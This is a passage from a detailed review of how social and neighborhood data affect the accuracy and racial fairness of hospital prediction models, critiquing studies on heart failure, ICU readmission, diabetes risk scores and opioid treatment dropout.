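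Zheng and colleagues then fitted a model that gives each hospital its own baseline, so that it largely compares patients within the same hospital. The differences by race and ethnicity shrank or reversed. Black patients stayed longer mostly because they were more often in hospitals with long stays.

A patient counted as "underdiagnosed" may be one whose illness the model assessed correctly. If a Black patient's hospital keeps people longer than their illness would suggest, a model with only clinical inputs will tend to predict too short a stay. When the patient stays longer than predicted, the researchers count a false negative, even if the error comes from the hospital's effect on length of stay. This is a form of label bias, because the length of a stay depends partly on how the hospital works.

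Social inputs could then narrow the gap by indirectly identifying the patient's hospital. People tend to use hospitals near home, and the registry study of ZIP codes found that hospitals with especially long stays for Black patients drew more of their patients from areas with many immigrants and people who do not speak English. A random forest with 15 facts about a ZIP code can pick up such a pattern without the hospital as an input. Researchers could test this explanation by adding the social data to a forest that already includes the hospital. If the social data no longer helped, they had been a proxy for the hospital.

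The longer stays still matter. Hospitals that mostly serve Black patients may have less money, fewer staff or worse links to nursing homes, and a difference between hospitals can itself be a racial inequality. The extra days also brought patients no visible benefit. Zheng and colleagues found that Black, Hispanic and Indigenous patients were no more likely than white patients to leave with the recommended heart failure drugs. *Equity in Heart Failure Care* (2024), another study from the same registry, found equal care on most quality measures, but differences within hospitals in the use of one newer drug and of pacemakers that resynchronize the heartbeat. The size of these differences varied by hospital.

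Whether the composite is a bad target depends on how the model is used. A hospital that wants to know how many beds it will need next week, or which patients should see a discharge planner on the first day, needs to predict long stays whatever their cause. For that purpose, the Northwestern model's false negatives are real misses, and catching more of them among Black patients is useful. If doctors read the score as a measure of how ill someone is, the social inputs may mislead them by raising the scores of patients who are waiting for a nursing home.

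### Other patients and other outcomes

Li, Wang and Luo used a single registry, so their result depends on its hospitals and on how those hospitals record ZIP codes. Studies elsewhere support parts of it.

*Fairness gaps in Machine learning models* (2024) also found that performance differed by sex, race and socioeconomic status in models predicting hospital admissions and emergency visits for heart failure patients who receive nursing care at home. The direction of these gaps is less consistent. In *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, for one of the two main types of the disease, their Florida model missed Black patients 0.78 times as often as white patients.

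*Effects of neighborhood-level data on performance and algorithmic equity* (2021) did not find the same benefit from social inputs. The study predicted 30-day hospital readmission for 1,316 Philadelphia residents treated for heart failure in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Adding the Area Deprivation Index to a regression with clinical and demographic variables did not significantly change accuracy or the difference between white and non-white patients.

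The Philadelphia team measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The model without the index scored 0.13 overall, 0.12 for white patients and 0.13 for non-white patients.

Comparing these scores shows little. In Fensore and colleagues' data on 39,066 heart failure patients, 17% returned to the hospital within 30 days. If the Philadelphia rate was similar, a model that gave every patient the same 17% risk would have scored about 0.14, which would mean the clinical variables hardly helped either. The score also rises as the event rate approaches 50%, so a small difference between groups may only mean that one group returned more often.

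The test was also probably too small to detect a modest improvement for either group. If the researchers held back a quarter of the patients and a sixth of those were readmitted, it included only about 55 readmissions. The study did not count missed patients, so it cannot directly contradict the Northwestern finding.

But all the patients in the Philadelphia study came from one health system. If social inputs helped in the registry because they carried information about which hospital a patient was in, they would add much less in Philadelphia. This is only a guess, since the two studies predicted different outcomes, but a hospital could check it by testing, on its own records alone, whether adding neighborhood data still helps a model identify more long stays among Black patients.

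## Intensive care and readmission: neighborhood data linked to hospital records

Staff in an intensive care unit (ICU) monitor patients around the clock and test their blood often, so neighborhood data have to add information to already detailed clinical records. The main test of whether they do used records from a single hospital. Patients' addresses therefore couldn't improve predictions by revealing which hospital treated them, which is one possible explanation of the heart failure results.

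*Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) used MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymized records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that covers more than 70,000 ICU stays between 2008 and 2019. The database contains almost nothing about how patients live, apart from a few items such as insurance type and language.

### Linking the records to county data

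Yang and colleagues linked the Boston records to three public databases of social data.

| Database | Original purpose | Measures per county |
|---|---|---|
| County Health Rankings | Comparing the health of counties and its causes | 163 |
| Social Vulnerability Index | Judging how well communities would cope with disasters | 160 |
| Social Determinants of Health Database | Giving researchers social data in one place | 1,327 |

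Two of the databases also have figures for census tracts, which are much smaller than counties, but the researchers used county figures to reduce the risk that someone could identify a patient. When a ZIP code crossed county lines, they used a federal file that lists the share of its homes in each county, and treated that share as the probability that the patient lived there. They then attached the county's figures for the available year closest to the admission, and left out patients from other states.

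They named the result MIMIC-IV-SDOH and built it for other researchers to use. In *MIMIC-SDOH*, Moukheiber, Mahindre and colleagues (2024) later published a similar linkage of the same hospital records.

Massachusetts has only 14 counties. Boston shares one with three smaller towns, and that county contains some of the richest and poorest neighborhoods in the state. Linking the data by county therefore assigns the same 1,650 values to a banker and a homeless man admitted from Boston in the same year.

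The study included 42,665 adults who spent at least three days in the hospital, 68% of them white and 9% Black. The models predicted death in the hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days, and death within a year. For the last two, the researchers excluded patients who died in the hospital.

They trained models on 15 sets of inputs. Three sets contained only social data, one for each database. The other 12 came from three versions of the hospital record, each used alone and with each of the three databases:

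- tables of demographics, existing illnesses, first-day lab results and standard severity scores
- text from discharge notes, which they converted into weighted counts of 11,751 words
- the tables and the notes together

For each set they fitted logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained the models on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest, with no patient in both parts.

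Besides AUROC, they reported the false positive rate and recall, both at a threshold of 50% predicted risk. Recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged, or one minus the false negative rate. They also reported expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates across groups of patients sorted by predicted risk, where zero is perfect.

### Better calibration, but more missed deaths

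XGBoost models that used social data alone predicted poorly, with an AUROC below 0.60 for every outcome. Among the best models that used the full hospital record, adding social data did not improve AUROC with any database or any type of model.

| Outcome and inputs | AUROC | Calibration error | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, record only | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
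| With County Health Rankings | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Readmission, record only | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| With Social Vulnerability Index | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Death within a year, record only | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| With Social Vulnerability Index | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Adding social data to the model for death in the hospital cut both the calibration error and the false positive rate by more than half, but the model also missed more deaths. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, the model without social data flags 61 of the deaths and raises 81 false alarms, while the model with social data flags 47 and raises 36 false alarms. Since the two models rank patients about equally well, a hospital could get much the same result by raising the threshold on the model without social data.

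A model can have a low false positive rate and still miss most deaths. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) tested several fairness techniques for predicting deaths in the same Boston database. One technique, which gives some training records more weight than others, pushed the false positive rate close to zero in every ethnic group, but it caught only about 15% to 45% of the deaths, while the other models caught roughly 70% or more.

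The better calibration is harder to dismiss because a threshold change can't produce it, but it may have little to do with social data. In the readmission data, only about 6% of patients came back within 30 days, so a calibration error of 0.39 implies an average predicted risk of around 45%. Errors this large usually come from class weighting, a training setting that counts each rare case many times over. It helps a model learn from rare events but inflates its predicted risks. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they used it. They did choose each model's settings by AUROC, which does not penalize inflated predictions, so two models could easily end up with different amounts of inflation for reasons unrelated to their inputs.

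This also seems to have happened in *Impact of social determinants of health on improving the LACE index* (Belouali, Bai and colleagues, 2022), which predicted readmission for 316,558 patients in Maryland. The starting model used the four items of the LACE index: length of stay, urgency of admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. It ranked patients reasonably well, but its probabilities were less accurate than giving every patient the average risk of 11%. Its Brier score was 0.22, compared with 0.10 for the average.

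Adding codes for individual social problems such as homelessness cut the Brier score to 0.09 but raised the AUROC by only 0.004. Adding county data instead left the Brier score at 0.22. Homelessness codes appeared in only 0.1% of records, so they can't plausibly have corrected predictions for a whole state. Belouali and colleagues let their software choose the class weights separately for each model, which is a much more likely cause.

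Rescaling predicted risks to match observed rates is a standard way to correct calibration and needs no new data. If Yang and colleagues had rescaled every model before comparing them, any remaining difference in calibration would be better evidence that social inputs help.

### Black patients with diabetes

Yang and colleagues also studied vulnerable groups, partly because Belouali and colleagues had found that social data helped Black patients most. They chose patients with diabetes, which is strongly linked to social conditions, and trained separate models for all diabetic patients and for those who were Black (1,710 patients), female, over 75 or not English-speaking.

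For each group, they counted how often social data significantly improved or worsened calibration error, false positive rate or recall. Three versions of the record, three databases, three outcomes and three measures make 81 possible comparisons. For Black patients, social data significantly improved 7 and worsened 7. (One of the worsenings may be a slip, because the detailed results show calibration error falling in that case, from 0.30 to 0.26.)

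The researchers seem to have made 27 comparisons rather than 81, because they tested only the best social database for each outcome and version of the record. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 27 comparisons, or about four in 81, two in each direction. The fourteen significant results are far more than that, so the models with social data did perform differently, but they were worse as often as they were better.

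All 14 changes come from six pairs of models. Each cell below gives the figure without social data, then the figure with it.

| Outcome and record used | AUROC | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, tables | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.19 → 0.38 | 0.31 → 0.56 |
| Readmission, notes | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.01 → 0.17 | 0.02 → 0.20 |
| Death within a year, full record | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.13 → 0.26 | 0.52 → 0.66 |
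| Readmission, full record | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.17 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.14 |
| Death within a year, tables | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.27 → 0.17 | 0.59 → 0.41 |
| Death in hospital, notes | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.06 → 0.01 | 0.19 → 0.07 |

In the first three pairs, the model with social data flagged more patients, so it caught more cases but raised more false alarms. In the other three, it flagged fewer patients, so it caught fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms. AUROC hardly changed in any pair. Most of the improvements in one column therefore come with a loss in the next, and a hospital could get either kind of change by changing the threshold for flagging patients.

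The significance tests can't establish whether social data caused these shifts. Yang and colleagues repeatedly resampled patients, which measures how much a result depends on who was in the test set, but not how much a model changes when it is retrained with slightly different settings. With about 1,200 Black diabetic patients to train on, that change could be large. They could have checked by replacing the social data with columns of random numbers. If random numbers moved recall and false positives as much, the shifts would not be evidence about social conditions.

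The test set was also small. It would have held about 500 Black diabetic patients and, at the whole cohort's 6% readmission rate, about 30 readmissions. The fall in recall from 0.24 to 0.14 would then mean that the model missed about three more readmissions. Small numbers also limit Noman and colleagues' results for Black patients. Their model caught 94% of deaths among Black women on Medicare and 40% among Black women with private or other insurance, but the 40% is based on five deaths.

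Yang and colleagues' results for Black patients don't support their conclusion that social data "can improve data-limited model fairness for specific subpopulations". As many results worsened as improved, and a model trained and tested only on Black patients can't show whether a gap between Black and white patients has narrowed. Testing that would take one model for everyone, with errors counted separately for each race. Results were better for diabetic patients over 75, with five improvements and one worsening, which may be worth checking in a larger sample.

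The racial gap may have been small to begin with. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) describes another readmission model built on MIMIC-IV, in which AUROC differed by 0.011 between racial groups and the false negative rate by 3.4 percentage points.

### Who gets the false alarms

Besides using social data as inputs, Yang and colleagues used it to audit their models. They compared false positive rates across groups for the readmission models covering all ICU patients. The rates were higher for Black, female and older patients, and for patients from areas with low incomes, few high school graduates or many public transit commuters.

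The researchers suspect that the models pass on biases in the health system. That is possible, but the groups may also differ in risk, which alone gave groups A and B different false positive rates in the earlier invented example. Only a calibration check within each group could distinguish these explanations, and it matters here because the models badly overestimated risk for patients overall.

The researchers plotted the false positive rates with and without social inputs, but did not claim that the racial gap narrowed. They value the audit because it points to things a hospital could act on. If patients from areas with few cars are missing follow-up appointments, the hospital can arrange rides, which it would not know to do from a racial gap alone.

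### Were the areas too large?

Yang and colleagues suggest several reasons why social data added so little. One is that area averages are imprecise, especially when people within an area differ a lot, and counties are very large.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models*, had already tried much smaller areas. They studied 19,941 admissions to an academic medical center in New York City and matched patients to census tracts, which usually have 1,200 to 8,000 residents. They started with the Simplified HOSPITAL score, which adds up points for low hemoglobin, low sodium, discharge from a cancer ward, an urgent admission, earlier admissions and a long stay. The outcome, death or a potentially avoidable readmission within 30 days, followed 15.1% of admissions.

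The score's C statistic was 0.66. It rose to 0.67 when tract data, individual data from the hospital record, or both were added, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The tract data differed little between patients who were readmitted or died and the rest. Median tract income averaged $104,402 for the first group and $103,763 for the second, and unemployment was almost identical.

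Social data did help in the three groups that Zhang and colleagues expected to be more vulnerable. With both kinds of data, the C statistic rose from 0.70 to 0.73 for patients on Medicaid and for obese patients, and from 0.66 to 0.68 for those aged 65 or over. Across all patients and the three groups, five of the 12 comparisons were significant, all of them improvements, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. This is better evidence of a subgroup benefit than the Boston results, although the gains are small and the models remained poorly calibrated in all three groups.

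This is still not evidence about race. Zhang and colleagues reported no separate result for Black patients, who made up 18% of admissions. They also counted race as an individual social factor, so their models can't show whether social data could replace it. The Boston comparison has a similar limit because Yang and colleagues' tables already included basic demographics.

The Boston data may not have been as coarse as Yang and colleagues describe. The income groups in their audit run from $10,446 to $250,001. No Massachusetts county has a median household income near either figure, so the audit, at least, must have used smaller areas, perhaps ZIP codes or tracts. If the prediction models did too, the size of the counties can't explain why the models gained nothing from neighborhood data.

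### Were the patients too alike?

Another explanation is that patients at one hospital come from similar places. Yang and colleagues tested this with data from All of Us, a National Institutes of Health research program that enrolls volunteers. Their sample included 13,324 patients from 49 states, 26% of them Black, and was not limited to intensive care stays. Social conditions varied much more in this group than in the Boston one.

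Only readmission could be tested in All of Us, because most participants are still alive. Adding social data left the AUROC at 0.60, while the false positive rate went from 0.35 to 0.34 and recall from 0.47 to 0.46. Social data alone had an AUROC of 0.53, lower than the 0.57 in Boston, though the greater variation in All of Us should have helped.

The All of Us check covers more varied patients but uses coarser social data. The researchers had only seven social measures, matched by the first three digits of the ZIP code, an area that holds several hundred thousand people on average. Finer data may still improve the predictions. The researchers also gave no separate results for Black patients, who were a much larger share here than in Boston.

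Obuobi, Chua and colleagues (2021), in *Social determinants of health and hospital readmissions*, studied 37,105 admissions at the University of Chicago, where 80% of the patients were Black and 63% came from areas of extreme poverty. Adding tract data to the original HOSPITAL score did not improve its C statistic, which was 0.735 without the data and 0.713 with them. Social data still did not help when the researchers drew a smaller sample balanced between types of neighborhood, so that poor areas no longer dominated.

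Belouali and colleagues found a more encouraging result in Maryland, where adding individual codes and county data to LACE raised the AUROC from 0.698 to 0.708 overall and by 0.016 for Black patients, the largest gain of any group. The study included more than 100,000 Black patients, so their gain is probably not due to chance. The county data came from County Health Rankings, one of the databases that did not improve AUROC in Boston.

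The difference may come from how county boundaries are drawn. Maryland counts the city of Baltimore, which is poor and mostly Black, separately from its suburbs, so its county figures are more informative about a Black patient's surroundings than Boston's are. The Maryland data also cover every hospital in the state, which again raises the possibility that a patient's address partly identifies the hospital.

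### Does illness matter more?

Yang and colleagues also suggest that when a patient is critically ill, their current condition matters more than the circumstances that led to it. A model of heart failure patients from the same Boston hospital seems to fit this. *Explainable mortality prediction models incorporating social health determinants and physical frailty*, discussed above, ranks primary language 13th among predictors of death in the hospital, 4th for death within 90 days and 2nd for death within a year.

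The language variable looks unreliable, though. *Explainable mortality prediction models incorporating social health determinants and physical frailty* classes 30% of the survivors and 68% of those who died within 90 days as non-English speakers. Among Yang and colleagues' patients, who came from the same hospital and partly the same years, the share was 10%. Many of the "non-English" patients may have had no language on record, in which case the model learned partly from gaps in the records.

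Adding social data raised the AUROC of Yang and colleagues' predictions of death within a year only from 0.85 to 0.86. This suggests that acute illness does not fully explain the small benefit of social data, which should have helped more with this outcome because patients had gone home to their neighborhoods.

A better explanation may be that medical records already contain much of the information in neighborhood data. *Neighborhood Socioeconomic Deprivation and 30-Day Outcomes After Admission for Common Gastrointestinal Conditions*, a nationwide study, found that patients from deprived areas were more often readmitted for several conditions. Most of these differences disappeared after adjustment for patients' characteristics, access to care and the hospitals that treated them.

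Obuobi and colleagues also argue that the clinical score already reflects social conditions. This fits poorly with their finding that social data explained only 0.2% of the score. If the score reflected the effects of living in a poor neighborhood, the neighborhood should predict it better. Tract data seem to have had little relation to either the score or readmission in their hospital.

How much social data helps probably also depends on how much clinical data the model starts with. The clearest gains came from adding social data to LACE, which has four items, and the Simplified HOSPITAL score, which has six. Yang and colleagues started with lab results, severity scores and thousands of words of notes, which left less for social data to add.

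Zhang (2026), in *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk*, reports a much bigger effect. In 3,018 patients, neighborhood data appeared to raise the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.79. But the paper also reports an AUROC of 0.68 for its logistic regression and 0.79 for its XGBoost model, so the comparison may have changed the type of model along with the inputs. The other boosted-tree models also scored close to 0.79. A fair test would run XGBoost with and without the neighborhood data.

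Yang and colleagues expect individual-level data to predict better than any area average. Cromer, Hysong and colleagues (2026) found in *Practical Considerations for using Social Determinants of Health for Disease Prediction* that many of their disease risk scores improved when they combined both kinds of data. When Yang and colleagues did their work, fewer than 15% of All of Us participants had completed the survey that asks for individual-level data.

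## Individual social factors taken from patient records

Clinicians seldom enter diagnosis codes for social problems. Ronaghi, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Insight from Unstructured Data*, cite a study that found such a code in 1.9% of hospital admissions. Doctors and nurses write about money, work and housing in their notes, however, so several research groups have used software to turn the notes into model inputs for individual patients.

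### How software reads a note

Software searches patient records for passages about a topic such as employment, assigns each passage to a category such as "employed" or "unemployed", and combines the categories from many visits into one value per patient. The prediction model then uses that value as it would a lab result.

The simplest programs search for keywords and make predictable errors. "Denies being homeless" and "volunteers with the homeless" both contain the word "homeless". A sentence about a lost job may refer to the patient's son. An eviction from ten years ago can appear in new notes because clinicians copy old text into them. Developers can add rules for such cases or train a language model on hand-labeled passages.

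A strict keyword list produces fewer false matches but misses more patients. In *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction*, Gou, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately strict list to fill gaps in their employment data, and still had to classify 95% of patients as "other".

Large language models can identify social factors without a keyword list. Ronaghi and colleagues interviewed 65 older people with type 2 diabetes at a Stanford clinic about their lives. For each topic, a search program picked out the relevant excerpts and passed them to a ChatGPT model, which rated the patient's situation from 1 to 5 and supported the rating with quotations. If the patient had not mentioned the topic, the model was supposed to answer −1. The model sometimes repeated the same facts under similar topics, and about 17% of the ratings were missing.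 The researchers checked the ratings by hand for only five interviews.

The ratings hardly helped to predict A1C, a measure of average blood sugar, but 65 patients are too few for a real test. Even predictions from the patients' lab results, which included glucose, were no better than guessing the average. The researchers asked several language models to judge from the interviews alone whether each patient's A1C was low, medium or high. The models reached 60% accuracy, below the 66% they would have reached by answering "medium" every time.

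Extraction errors can create a racial gap if they are more common in one group. Gou and colleagues cite a program that searched notes for opioid misuse and missed 32% of the Black patients who had it, compared with 17% of the white patients. Comparable figures for social factors are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from a Kaiser Permanente study, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026), that used medical records to predict which patients would report trouble with food, money or housing. The AUROC was 0.68, so records are only a rough guide to what patients report, but performance held up across racial and ethnic groups.

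### What "unknown" means to a model

For most social factors, most patients' notes contain no information. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score for Identifying Increased Social Risk*, studied 10,192 patients with type 2 diabetes at University of Florida Health. They extracted social factors from the notes with software their group had built for cancer research, and recorded "unknown" wherever it found nothing.

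| Recorded as "unknown" | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 77% | 81% |
| Housing | 51% | 61% |
| Financial constraints | 42% | 54% |
| Food security | 26% | 34% |
| Employment | 24% | 29% |

Black patients' records had fewer gaps on every topic, although poorer patients' records are often less complete. Clinicians may ask about housing mainly when they suspect a problem, or they may suspect one more readily in Black patients. Patients who visit more often also have more notes to search.

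Missing data can itself affect a model's predictions. In an earlier draft, *Developing A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), "unknown" housing affected the predictions more than any other value and lowered the predicted risk of hospitalization, probably because healthier patients see doctors less and have shorter records. Housing was also the top predictor overall, which the researchers took as a sign that unstable housing is a cause worth acting on. But only 80 patients (0.8%) were homeless or in a shelter, so the variable mostly separates patients whose notes mention stable housing from patients whose notes don't mention housing at all.

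The diabetes software recorded 69% of patients as food insecure, which is hard to believe, and it had no category for people with enough to eat. The later dataset used by Gou and colleagues has a food category called "Nourished/well-develop", which resembles a stock phrase from physical examinations. If the diabetes software matched the same phrase, many of the patients it recorded as food insecure were well fed.

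### Heart failure in Florida

Yeh and colleagues used notes from the same health system to study 6,207 patients admitted with heart failure between 2016 and 2022. They predicted whether a patient would die or return to the hospital with heart failure within six months. They built separate models for the two main types of the disease, which differ in ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Ejection fraction is near normal in "preserved" heart failure (1,417 patients) and low in "reduced" heart failure (4,790).

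The individual inputs covered nine topics from the notes, including education, occupation, money and living conditions. Yeh and colleagues had no figures on how accurately the software extracted them. The area inputs were 968 county measures from 2019. These are the C statistics for logistic regression:

| Inputs | Preserved | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | 0.586 | 0.637 |
| With individual factors | 0.581 | 0.649 |
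| With individual and area factors | 0.603 | 0.641 |

Individual factors slightly improved the predictions for one type of heart failure and slightly worsened them for the other. Area factors did the reverse. The abstract compares only the top and bottom rows, so social inputs appear to have helped with both types.

The researchers gave no confidence intervals for the differences and call the gains only descriptive. They tested on a fifth of the patients, including about 280 who had heart failure with preserved ejection fraction. If a quarter of those had the outcome, each C statistic in that column has a margin of error of about 0.08. The differences between models are more certain than that because every model was tested on the same patients, but a difference of 0.017 could still easily be chance. In the reduced ejection fraction column, the margin is about 0.04 and the largest difference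 is 0.012.

County data had already failed to improve predictions in Boston, and they were also a poor test of area-level inputs. All 968 values give the model no more information than the county's name would. The health system's hospitals in Gainesville and Jacksonville are in different counties, so a gain could again partly reflect which hospital the patient used.

### Correcting a model's errors by race

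The model that missed Black patients 0.78 times as often as white patients, mentioned earlier, was the one for preserved heart failure. That ratio could come down to very few people. About 40% of the patients were Black, so the test set may have held about 28 Black patients who died or were readmitted. If the model missed half of the white patients with the outcome, a ratio of 0.78 means it missed 11 of the 28 instead of 14. (The paper's percentages for race and ethnicity add up to 126%, so even the size of the groups is uncertain.)

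The researchers treated the ratio as a bias and applied a correction method called Disparate Impact Remover, which moved it to 0.87. This step is separate from adding social inputs and changes the data before training. For an input such as a measure of financial strain, the method ranks Black and white patients separately, then assigns the same value to patients who have the same rank in their own group. The median Black patient and the median white patient therefore look equally strained. A weaker setting moves the values only part of the way toward these shared values.

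This correction works against the purpose of social inputs. Developers add financial strain so that the model can account for Black patients' greater average hardship, but the correction removes that average difference and leaves only how strained a patient is compared with others of the same race. In its standard form, the method also requires each new patient's race, so the corrected model still uses race.

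A ratio closer to 1 may not mean that anyone is better off. Suppose the model originally missed 50 of every 100 white patients with the outcome and 39 of every 100 Black patients. It could reach a ratio of 0.87 either by missing about five fewer white patients or by missing about five more Black patients.

Yeh and colleagues also tried two other methods:

- Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess a patient's race from the first model's predictions, and trains the first model to predict well while making that guess fail. For reduced heart failure, it moved the ratio of Hispanic to white false negative rates from 1.22 to 0.99.
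- Calibrated equalized odds adjusts predictions after training. It replaces the predictions of some randomly chosen patients, in the group with fewer errors, with that group's average risk. This narrows the gap by making the model worse for those patients.

All three methods brought the error rates closer together, at some cost to the C statistic.

### A polysocial risk score

A polysocial risk score combines many social factors into one number. Huang and colleagues built theirs to predict whether a patient with diabetes would be hospitalized for any reason within a year. The inputs were the factors from notes, the type of insurance and 114 measures of the patient's surroundings, such as food access, walkability and crime. The score did not use lab results or diagnoses, so its accuracy measures how well social data predict hospitalization on their own, not how much they would add to a clinical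 model.

The researchers trained the score on patients from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on patients from 2021. Of the 5% of patients with the highest scores, 28.1% were hospitalized within a year, compared with 2.2% of the 10% with the lowest scores. The researchers fitted both XGBoost and ridge regression, a linear model that keeps the weight on each input small. The table gives the C statistic for each set of inputs and the ratio of Black to white false negative rates.

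| Inputs | C statistic | Ratio, XGBoost | Ratio, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual factors | 0.70 to 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Area factors | 0.60 to 0.62 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| Both | 0.72 | 1.03 | 1.44 |

Individual factors predicted much better than area factors and produced smaller racial gaps. Adding area data to the ridge model raised the C statistic by 0.01 or 0.02 but increased the ratio from 1.18 to 1.44, so the model missed relatively more of the Black patients who were hospitalized. In the earlier draft, Huang and colleagues suggest that the area data may have caused this bias.

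The researchers do not explain how. One possibility is that Black patients' neighborhoods were more alike. The local rate of serious assault, which the researchers link directly to hospitalization, varied less than half as much among Black patients as among white patients. If the area data gave most Black patients a similar, middling risk, few would cross a high threshold. The area data may also have a simpler problem. They report averaging the measures over a 250-mile radius, which would cover most of Florida and give nearly everyone the same values, but they probably meant 250 meters.

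Disparate Impact Remover lowered the ridge model's ratio from 1.44 to 1.07 and its C statistic from 0.72 to 0.71. Calibrated equalized odds came closest to equal error rates, but the C statistic fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing. For Hispanic patients, Disparate Impact Remover and adversarial debiasing overcorrected, so the models missed a larger share of white patients than of Hispanic patients.

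XGBoost had a ratio of 1.03 without correction and was about as accurate as the other model, so choosing it would have nearly closed the Black-white gap.

Huang and colleagues also report that the score explains 33.8% of the risk of hospitalization after adjustment for clinical factors (40.3% in the earlier draft), and they attribute that share to unmet social needs. Neither figure supports this interpretation, because the score includes smoking, Medicare coverage (largely a marker of age) and the "unknowns".

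### The same score in other patients

In August 2026, Gou and colleagues tested an adapted version of the score on 17,857 adults in the same health system's primary care clinics, whether or not they had diabetes. They used 13 inputs, all individual-level and mostly from patients' answers to screening questions. Race was one of the inputs, so the study did not test whether social data can replace race.

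Without retraining, the score had an AUROC of about 0.40, which is worse than chance because it tended to rank patients who were hospitalized as safer than those who were not. Gou and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups of patients. The inputs also changed meaning when they came from questionnaires instead of notes, and an "unknown" that once marked a healthy patient with few records may have marked something else.

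After the researchers retrained the model on 70% of the new patients, the AUROC reached 0.671. Age was the strongest predictor. The data behind this result look unreliable. The records list 99.9% of patients as having no insurance payment and 93% as having financial constraints. Smoking status is unknown for 99% of patients, and drug use is unknown for all of them.

Only 4.2% of the patients went into the hospital, so the researchers tried two standard ways of helping a model learn from rare events. Oversampling repeats the records of patients who had the outcome, and undersampling discards most of those who did not. They applied no separate bias-correction method. These are the false negative rates for XGBoost:

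| Training data | Black patients | White patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 99.8% | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| Oversampling | 58.1% | 53.1% | 1.10 |
| Undersampling | 37.5% | 38.8% | 0.97 |

The model in the top row had the highest AUROC and the most equal error rates, and Gou and colleagues conclude that accuracy and fairness can go together. However, its error rates are equal because it flagged almost nobody. The undersampling result is more interesting because the error rates are similar and the model catches most cases, though it must also raise many more false alarms.

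The researchers later chose a different threshold for the model in the table's top row. At that threshold, the model flagged 671 of 5,355 test patients, including 32% of those who were hospitalized. The error rates in the table were calculated at another threshold, so they do not describe the version a clinic would use.

### False alarms in opioid treatment

Individual social factors can also make a model flag too many people. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) trained four types of model to predict which patients would drop out early from treatment for opioid addiction. They used national records of 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes in which patients were due to receive methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone. The 25 inputs included employment, schooling, housing, drug use, region and race.

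The best model, which used boosted decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.69. Every model's false positive rate was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients. Based on the gaps and ratios in the paper, the best model's rates were about 57% for Black patients and 30% for white patients. It also missed a smaller share of the Black patients who dropped out, about 21% compared with 44% of the white patients who did.

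The model rated Black patients as higher-risk overall. They did drop out more often than white patients (60% versus 53%), but the model exaggerated the gap, flagging about 70% of Black patients and 44% of white patients. The threshold may explain part of this exaggeration, because a small difference in average risk can put many more people from one group above it. Checking calibration within each race would show how much of it is real overestimation.

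Wang and colleagues looked at who the falsely flagged patients were:

| Wrongly flagged as likely to drop out | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 84% | 73% |
| Did not reach grade 12 | 35% | 24% |
| Over 55 | 30% | 6% |
| Injected drugs | 28% | 59% |

They suggest that the model learned social patterns instead of clinical risk. A crude model that flags every unemployed patient as likely to drop out illustrates how this could happen. Its false positive rate in any group is the share of unemployed people among the patients who stay in treatment. If that share is 80% for Black patients and 70% for white patients, the false positive rates differ by ten percentage points, even if unemployment raises the risk of dropping out equally in both groups.

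Employment only weakly predicted dropout in these data, and schooling was an even weaker predictor. About 55% of unemployed patients dropped out, compared with 52% of those working full time. Region was a much stronger predictor, with 70% dropping out in the West and 49% in the Northeast, so differences in where Black and white patients live may explain some of the gap. The table also compares falsely flagged Black patients only with falsely flagged white patients. If 84% of all Black patients in treatment were unemployed, unemployment would not distinguish those falsely flagged from the rest.

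Removing race and the other demographic inputs left accuracy about the same and did not eliminate the gaps, so other inputs were acting as proxies for the demographic ones. Wang and colleagues could test whether the social inputs (employment, schooling and housing) contributed to the false positive gap by retraining the models without them and seeing whether the gap shrank.

Some of the false alarms may not be real errors, because the researchers counted a patient as dropping out only if the patient stopped coming. Patients who died, went to jail or were expelled by the clinic counted as not dropping out. A man whom the model flagged as likely to leave treatment is therefore a false positive if he went to jail a month later. This label bias would inflate the false positive rate for Black patients if clinics expel them or police arrest them more often.

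### What the corrections cost

Wang and colleagues tested three corrections, which act at different stages. Reweighing changes how much each training record counts, using this formula for a patient's race and outcome:

weight = (share of patients of that race × share with that outcome) / share with both

In these data, each Black patient who dropped out counts as 0.90 of a record, and each who did not counts as 1.15 records. The weights for white patients stay close to 1. Weighting gives both races the same dropout rate, which removes the real seven-point difference from the data the model learns from.

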